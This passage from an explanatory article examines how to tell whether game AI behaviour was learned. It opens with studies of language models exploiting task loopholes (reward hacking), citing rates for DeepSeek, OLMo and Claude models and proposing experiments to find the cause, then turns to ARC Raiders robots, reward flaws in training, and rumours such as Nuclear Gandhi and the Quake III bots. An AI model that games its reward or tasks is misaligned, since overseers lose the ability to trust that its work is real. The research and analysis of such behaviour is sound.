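Thaman found a far bigger gap between two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after that stage, exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. But all of their later training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Differences in ability also complicate comparisons between models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat.

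A model could also have learned the behaviour by imitating text. Its training data may well include descriptions of game exploits, or the written reasoning of other models that exploited their tasks. In one of the four pairs, the first model, a version of OLMo, had already learned to imitate reasoning from two models trained with reinforcement learning, and it showed the smallest increase afterwards. We would expect this if it had already learned part of the behaviour by imitation, though this is only one pair.

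Finally, the model may work out the exploit from its prompt. If someone tells it to win and gives it access to the game's files, it can reason that editing a file would let it win. The evidence for this is mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the models they tested exploited more with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, but the difference was often small. The two Claude models exploited as much or more with no reasoning. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

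A model's written reasoning isn't enough to identify learned reward exploitation. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that a model trained with reinforcement learning may only be putting into words what the earlier model did silently.

Memory can also make exploitation look learned. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that kept their memory of earlier Wordle games often needed several games to discover the hidden solution and then kept using it. Clearing the memory removes this behavior.

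Different comparisons could separate these explanations.

| Possible source | What to compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in earlier training | Copies of one model after reinforcement learning in tasks with loopholes and in repaired versions of the same tasks | The first copy exploits the new game more often |
| Imitation of text | Copies trained with and without texts that describe or demonstrate exploits, before any reinforcement learning | The copy that saw those texts exploits the game more often |
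| Reasoning from the prompt | One frozen model under different stated goals and rules | The exploit appears when the prompt makes it useful and stops when it doesn't |
| Memory of earlier games | One frozen model with its memory kept and with it cleared | The exploit persists only while the memory does |

Each comparison needs a check on ability, which investigators can do by openly asking every copy to use the loophole and counting how many succeed. If a copy fails even when asked, the fact that it didn't use the loophole in the ordinary game doesn't show what its training encouraged. Investigators should also include a game and a bug invented after the model was trained, so that it can't have read about them. A model that exploits a bug in chess may be recalling something it read about chess programs.

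## What can be established without the game's code?

Players, journalists and editors of incident databases usually have no training records and no way to retrain the AI. They have videos, statements from the studio, and whatever files came with their copy of the game. These are often enough to establish that a behaviour happens, but its cause is harder to establish. People attribute behaviour to learning when a typing error caused it, and they also describe bugs that never existed.

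### What players believed about ARC Raiders

In ARC Raiders, which Embark released in October 2025, players scavenge for equipment while avoiding robots and one another. PC Gamer reported that some players believed the robots were studying their hiding places and finding better firing angles. One commenter predicted that the robots would start killing "rats" (players who lie in wait for others) because they knew where rats hid.

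The players had some grounds for this idea, which PC Gamer traced to a 2021 account by Tom Solberg, a machine-learning engineer at Embark. 80 Level's *Embark Discusses Using Machine Learning in Animation* summarised his account, saying that the team trained machines to walk by giving them rewards "like virtual dog treats", and that a machine could adapt immediately when something hit it. Solberg meant that the machine would regain its balance, but readers could easily take "adapt" to mean "learn".

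Embark's publicity was even less precise. In December 2025, Embark Studios' *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3* advertised a film about using machine learning to simulate "real intelligence and tactical thinking". Singh-Blom (2026) wrote in *Learning to Move*, the abstract of his Game Developers Conference (GDC) talk, that the team had taught its AI to "walk, run, stumble, and fight with intent". Inven Global's *Nexon Reveals ARC Raiders Reboot Story at GDC 2026* then previewed the talk as being about systems that learn on their own.

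When interviewers asked directly, Embark's staff claimed much less. Before launch, design director Virgil Watkins said in PCGamesN's *Arc Raiders dev "in no way uses generative AI whatsoever"* that reinforcement learning was for the locomotion of larger, multi-legged machines. Chief creative officer Stefan Strandberg also limited it to the locomotion of some enemies, according to Push Square's *As ARC Raiders Takes Off, Developer Embark Defends Its Use of AI* (2025). In early 2026 Watkins denied outright that the robots were learning new techniques, and Singh-Blom told 80 Level that Embark does no online learning, meaning nothing trains while people play.

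Embark's film *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3 Build* contains interviews from 2024, about a year before the game had any players who could have started the rumour. In the film, a developer explains that machine learning moved the robots from one point to another and had no part in decisions. The later denials repeat this account, which makes them more credible than if the team had first given it in response to the rumour.

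### Who controls what in a robot

Whether a robot "learned" something depends on which part of it produced the behaviour. Besides learned walking and behaviour trees, ARC Raiders uses utility AI, which scores each available action with a formula written by developers and picks the highest-scoring one. Flying drones have no learned part. Singh-Blom said conventional control systems, like those of real drones, are good enough for them. A drone that seems to have learned to fly through doorways therefore probably did not learn it, although players apply the same theory to drones and walkers.

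A robot that walks on legs has not necessarily learned to walk. The developers in the film describe a prototype of a large enemy whose legs moved by procedural animation, in which code calculates each step from rules. The prototype was easier to control, but it took a couple of animators six months.

The boundary between learned and authored behaviour is less clear for attacks. Watkins's denial, in PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders full interview*, covered attacks too. But the film's interviewees mention a designer's request for a learned stomp, and describe separate trained components for patrolling, assault and melee that designers could combine. The team may have dropped the learned attacks between 2024 and 2026. Or both accounts may be true, with a designer's rule setting when the robot attacks and a network moving its legs during the attack. Either way, the robots' tactics are authored, but a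 player who says that a robot "learned to stomp" might be partly right.

The developers also deliberately let some robots cheat the game's physics. Singh-Blom described this aid, which the team calls "magic torque", at GDC, according to ConsolePCGaming's *Arc Raiders' enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood "magic" aid*, which draws on GamesRadar+'s coverage. A many-legged robot that has lost several legs may be unable to walk under the game's ordinary physics, so the code lets it apply small impulses that no real robot could produce. The reward includes a penalty for overusing them.

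As an invented example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per metre towards its target and loses 0.3 points each time it uses magic. With all its legs, it gains 0.1 metres per use, for a net loss of 0.2 points. With half its legs gone, it gains 0.8 metres per use, for a net gain of 0.5 points. Training will then favour magic only in the damaged robot. If the team had set the penalty at 0.05 points, healthy robots would also have gained from magic and might have learned to drift about while barely using their feet.

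If a crippled robot slides uphill, the cause could be a physics bug, an exploited reward whose penalty was too small, or the aid working as Embark intended. A player can't tell which from video alone, and only the developers' account points to the last explanation.

### The Leaper and the tunnel

A change Embark made to the Leaper, a jumping robot, explains much of what players noticed. A clip showed a streamer escaping a Leaper by ducking into a tunnel that it couldn't get through. According to FRVR's *Embark says Arc Raiders' robots don't learn "on player data"* (2026), Embark then improved the robot's pathing and detection so that the tunnel was no longer safe. PlayCentral's *ARC Raiders* describes the change as work on how well the robots perceive their surroundings.

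Singh-Blom's interview with 80 Level suggests why perception would matter. An earlier version of the robots' vision used a grid above the robot to measure the height of the ground. It worked outdoors but failed indoors, presumably because measuring from above a building gives the height of the roof instead of the floor. When the team improved it, robots that had been stuck outside could suddenly move through buildings without needing a new tactic. A behaviour tree that had always sent the Leaper after its target would now send it into the tunnel.

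Embark's staff watched the TikTok and YouTube clips and chose what to change. To players, this looked like adaptation, because a hiding place worked for a while and then the robots came in after them. The staff may well have retrained the Leaper's network to make the change, so "the developers changed it by hand" is accurate about who decided but may not fully describe how they did it.

PC Gamer told readers who had noticed the robots getting smarter that they were "gaslighting" themselves. That seems too harsh. Players were wrong about the cause, but Singh-Blom said it was "absolutely true" that the robots feel as if they are getting smarter, and the studio did improve some of them.

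### Unintended behaviour in training

The robots did learn some things nobody wanted, though the known examples come from development. The developers in Embark's film describe three, each with a different cause.

In one exercise, a robot had to walk to a flag, which jumped to a new place whenever the robot reached it. The closer the robot stood to the flag, the more reward it received. It learned to run up to the flag and stop just short of it.

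The robot can earn more by stopping just short of a flag than by touching it. Suppose each flag appears 50 metres away, the robot covers a metre per step, and the reward per step rises evenly from 0 at 50 metres to 1 at the flag. A robot that touches every flag averages about 0.5 per step, or 500 points in 1,000 steps. A robot that stops 10 centimetres from the first flag collects about 25 points on the way and almost 1 per step after that, or roughly 970 in total. This is a flawed reward, like the one in CoastRunners. Rewarding each metre of progress instead would remove the incentive to wait, as long as the code didn't also deduct 50 points when the flag jumped away.

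Another robot drove its foot into the ground faster than the server could keep up. The foot ended up inside the ground, and the robot used the overlap to bounce along. It exploited a weakness in the physics simulation, as the hiders did when they pushed ramps through walls.

Some robots also lifted all but two of their legs off the ground because they could move faster that way. The physics allowed it and the robots got where they were going, but they looked silly, and the designers had wanted them to look menacing. The reward evidently gave too little weight to appearance, which is hard to express as a number. Embark later trained its networks on animation data to guide the robots' movement, and Singh-Blom credits one such method, adversarial motion priors, with raising the quality enough to keep learned walking in the game.

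These anecdotes include no measurements, but the people telling them knew the rewards and watched the training. A player who sees a robot hopping strangely in the released game lacks that information, and so can't assume that the robot learned to bounce off the floor.

### Testing the studio's word

Embark's statements include at least two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that the robots' networks stay fixed between updates, which players can test reasonably well. The second is that Embark doesn't train the networks on records of what players do, which players can hardly test at all.

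For the first, they could choose two similar hiding places, one popular and one that almost nobody uses. They would hide in each for five minutes at a time, over many rounds, and count how often a robot finds them. If the robots learn from players in general, the rate at the popular place should climb between updates while the rate at the other stays about the same. If Embark's account is right, neither should change much until an update.

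Detecting a change in how often the robots find the player takes many attempts, not a single clip. If robots find the player in about 20% of attempts, and a group makes 100 attempts in the first week and 100 in the fourth, chance alone could produce a difference of 11 percentage points. With 400 attempts in each week, that margin shrinks to about 6 points, but several players would have to pool their results to collect that many.

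Even then, a server change or a different mix of players could spoil the comparison. A studio can change settings on its own servers without a download, as Frontier did when it removed upgrades from NPC ships in Elite Dangerous, so a change in the robots' behaviour between updates would not prove learning. Watkins also told PC Gamer that matchmaking in ARC Raiders, which decides who plays together, takes account of how people have acted towards other players over a series of rounds. Someone who stops shooting at people may therefore start meeting friendlier players. With more allies nearby to draw the robots away, the robots could seem to behave differently even if they had not changed, so the testers would have to record who else was near.

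Testing whether robots have learned one person's habits requires a different comparison, between a long-standing account and a new one at the same spot. If robots find the players on both accounts equally often, they are less likely to have learned an individual's habits.

None of this tests the second claim. If Embark secretly trained its robots on players' movements and released the result in an update, the new behaviour would arrive at the same time and in the same way as a change somebody made after watching TikTok. GamesRadar+'s *"When Arc Raiders was at its peak," Embark was burning 30 terabytes* reports that the studio recorded that much data every day to track every bullet. But such records can have many uses, and collecting them is not evidence of training on them. Singh-Blom also said that a robot trained only on real matches could fail as soon as somebody changed a level, so the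 team prefers artificial scenarios with randomly placed objects.

Inspecting a player's copy of the game probably wouldn't settle the matter either. Singh-Blom said the robots can't use cameras because the server would have to draw the images, which implies that their perception runs on Embark's machines. The best outside check would be a review by an independent engineer with access to the servers and the training code. Without that access, Embark could publish a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each network at each update. An auditor who found the same checksum on a live server weeks later would know that the file hadn't changed.

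The denial is currently credible. Several people in different jobs have given much the same account over several years, with technical detail, some of them before the rumour began. They also gave up a flattering story by denying it. But they all work for one company, and Strandberg was defending its use of AI tools when he spoke. A report can reasonably say that, according to Embark, the robots do not learn from players, and that nobody outside the company has shown otherwise.

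### A bug that never existed

A detailed technical explanation can be false. A well-known example concerns Gandhi, the Indian leader in Civilization (1991), a strategy game in which players lead historical nations. According to a popular but false story, a programming error made the peaceful Gandhi eager to use nuclear weapons.

The story's mechanism is an integer overflow. The game supposedly stored each leader's aggression as an unsigned byte, which can only hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Gandhi's aggression was 1, and the game subtracted 2 when his country adopted democracy. Because an unsigned byte can't hold −1, the value wrapped round to 255.

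The story succeeded partly because this kind of bug is real. NZ Skeptics' *Nuclear Gandhi* (2022) found that lecturers, including some teaching courses at Harvard, had used the story to warn programmers about choosing the wrong data type, and that many people claimed to have experienced the bug.

Sid Meier, who created Civilization, denied the story of the Gandhi bug in his 2020 memoir. GAMINGbible quotes him as saying that neither he nor Brian Reynolds, who programmed the sequel, used unsigned values for the leaders' traits. Nobody complained about such a bug when the games came out, and the studio never issued a fix. Meier traced the story to an entry that a user called Tunafish added to TV Tropes in 2012, about two decades after the game's release.

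According to NZ Skeptics, Reynolds remembers only three levels of aggression, with the lowest as the default for every leader. If that is right, the story has a further problem, because the same subtraction would have wrapped round for every leader who had kept the default, not just Gandhi.

TV Tropes' *Trivia / Civilization*, on the site where the story began, now offers an explanation for what the witnesses remembered. Leaders in the game attached a stock boast about nuclear weapons to every diplomatic reply. Players would have found it memorable coming from Gandhi, and they may have added the bug to their memories later, after reading about it. In later games the designers gave Gandhi a real fondness for nuclear weapons as a joke, which must have made the old story easier to believe.

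Meier and Reynolds wrote the programs, but they were recalling code from decades earlier and may have misremembered it. Anyone with the original game and a tool for viewing the computer's memory could check their accounts by finding Gandhi's aggression value and watching whether it changes when he adopts democracy. That would be better evidence than anyone's recollections.

### A bug that players could fix

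Aliens: Colonial Marines (2013) is the opposite case. Here the explanation began with an outsider and anybody who owned the game could test it.

The game's aliens were notoriously inept. PC Gamer's *All this time, Aliens* quotes a reviewer who saw them get stuck on the ceiling, fall off walls and run in circles. According to Engadget's *Did a single typo screw up the AI in 'Aliens: Colonial Marines'?* (2018), modder James Dickinson reported in late 2017 that PecanEngine.ini, a settings file in the PC version, contained a spelling mistake. The mistake was in a line meant to replace one piece of code with another, whose name ended in "AttachPawnToTeather" instead of "AttachPawnToTether".

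The name must match exactly, so one extra letter makes the replacement fail. TechPowerUp explains that, in theory, the aliens never received the AI parameters attached to their "zone tether". The name suggests that a tether ties an alien to part of the level, but the file alone doesn't show what the tether does.

Players could run a small version of the patch test on the racing game's barrier by opening the file, deleting the letter and playing the same level again. TechPowerUp reports that with the letter deleted, the aliens attacked sooner and flanked and leapt more often. Dickinson, quoted in COGconnected's *Note*, found them much more dangerous but admitted that they still sometimes stood still. Other people who tried the correction noticed less difference in some situations and found it hard to judge just by playing how much of the problem the typo had caused.

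A blind test could have avoided that uncertainty. Everyone who tried the correction knew which version they were playing and had probably read that the aliens would improve. A friend could toss a coin before each of ten rounds to decide which file to install, and the player could guess the version after each round. Someone guessing at random would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Timing how long the first alien takes to reach the player would be even better, because it would also show the size of the effect.

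Anyone can read the misspelt line, so the fault is certain. The before-and-after reports strongly support the claim that it impaired the aliens. It is much less certain that it was the main reason they performed poorly. Some aliens still stood about after the correction, which suggests that there were other causes, but nobody needed to propose that learning was one of them.

### The bots that learned peace

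In Quake III Arena (1999), a shooter by id Software, players can fill a match with computer-controlled fighters called bots. An anonymous poster on the forum 4chan said he had left 16 bots fighting on a server from 2007 to 2011 and returned to find them all standing still. PCR's *Game's bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013) repeats the claim that each bot's file had grown to 512 megabytes, or 8 gigabytes for all 16. The poster suggested the bots had learned that making peace was the best way to survive.

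The story reached national newspapers. The Independent's *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?* described the standoff as an apparent ceasefire, and T3's *Quake 3 Arena player leaves bots for 4 years* said the bots would learn as people played.

The game's documentation describes something quite different. Jean-Paul van Waveren, who programmed the bots under the name Mr Elusive, wrote an editing manual for id Software that lists the files that make up a bot character (Mr Elusive, 2000). One file holds the bot's characteristics, another holds its chat lines, and two more hold "fuzzy weights", one set for selecting weapons and one for judging which items are worth fetching.

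Mr Elusive explains that fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. For example, a bot can be short of health to degree 0.7, and a weight can turn that into a stronger preference for a medical kit. The resulting decisions are graded and fairly natural, but the grading doesn't involve learning, and the weights are settings that anyone can edit before the bot enters the game.

If some process had been adjusting those two sets of weights for four years, the bots might have come to prefer different guns or run for different items. To learn not to fight, they would also have needed an objective that rewarded leaving one another alone, and a way for that reward to change whether they fired. None of the news reports identified either.

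People who wanted learning bots in Quake III had to build them. For a thesis, Gerrits gave teams of characters neural networks and trained them with two search methods, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm optimiser. The trained teams did better than the game's own fuzzy-logic approach. This work would have been unnecessary if the ordinary bots already evolved strategies by themselves.

Somebody may really have found 16 motionless bots. A server that has run for four years could fail in many ways, and a stuck timer would be enough to stop a fight. He may also have made the whole thing up. The source code is open to inspection, and Sanglard notes in *Quake 3 Source Code Review* that the bots' code is in a separate project and that van Waveren wrote a long thesis explaining it. Even someone who can't read code could leave the bots fighting for a week and check whether any of their files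 have changed, as a reporter could have done in 2013 before publishing.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The table ranks public evidence by how much it usually reveals about the cause of a behaviour.

| Evidence, strongest first | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code or files that anyone can inspect | The misspelt line in Aliens: Colonial Marines | A real fault may not be the one that matters, and the important code may be on a server |
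| A programmer's account of the mechanism | Mark Allen's post about the Elite Dangerous weapons | It may depend on memory and covers only the part the programmer knows |
| A spokesperson's statement | Frontier's remark that a networking issue let the AI merge weapons | Loose wording, or an interest in protecting the studio |
| Repeatable player tests | Counting how often robots find a hidden player | Several causes may predict the same result |
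| A single clip | The streamer who escaped into a tunnel | It may show a rare accident, and it leaves out what happened before and after |
| A headline | The claims that Quake III bots found peace | The writer may have seen none of the evidence above |

The order would change if players wanted to know whether something happens at all, because a careful test is better evidence of that than a spokesperson's denial. Spokespeople rank higher here only because they can ask the programmers, and they lose that advantage if they haven't. Files and tests are stronger evidence together than separately. If correcting the misspelling had made no difference, it would have been only a curiosity, and if the aliens had become livelier after a large unofficial modification, players would have learned little about any one line.

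Detail should count in a source's favour only when the source was in a position to know it. The Gandhi story gave a mechanism as precise as Allen's, with a data type and exact numbers, but it did not come from anyone who had seen the code.

Ten articles may also amount to one piece of evidence if they share a source. ConsolePCGaming and Xboxdynasty's *ARC Raiders* both describe magic torque, but both draw on the same talk by Singh-Blom. The accounts of the Leaper and the tunnel in FRVR, PlayCentral and ConsolePCGaming's *Embark says ARC Raiders' robots still aren't thinking for themselves* all rely on what he told journalists. Their agreement shows that the outlets reported him consistently, but it doesn't independently confirm what he said.

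### How to report an unknown cause

A reporter who doesn't know the cause can still publish something useful and true. This wording would cover most cases:

> Players of [game] report that [characters] are [doing what the recordings show]. The recordings come from version [number] and date from [period]. [Studio] has not explained the cause. We do not know whether machine learning controls this behaviour.

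The description should cover only what can be seen in the game. "NPC ships are firing plasma accelerators many times faster than players can" was a fair account of the Elite Dangerous case in its first days, and it would have needed no correction later. "The AI is building new weapons" also claims that the AI built something and intended to. Words such as "learned", "evolved", "invented" and "worked out" all imply a process that produced the behaviour, so they should be used only when there is evidence of that process. "Bug" and "glitch" need the same care, since the code may be working as intended, and "unexpected behaviour" is a safer term.

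When the studio responds, the report should give the speaker's job and claim no more than the speaker did. For ARC Raiders, that might read: "Embark's machine-learning research lead says that the robots were trained at the studio to walk and do not learn from players. Nobody outside the company has verified this." Shortening this to "ARC Raiders doesn't use AI" or "its enemies use AI that learns" would be wrong.

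Incident databases need the same separation. An editor could keep one field for the observed behaviour, another for whether training produced it, and a third for the location of any defect. Any of these could be marked "unknown". Each answer should include its source and date, so that an editor who later finds a programmer's explanation can see which entries to change. The Elite Dangerous record would then show "unknown" in the most important fields until somebody added Allen's post.
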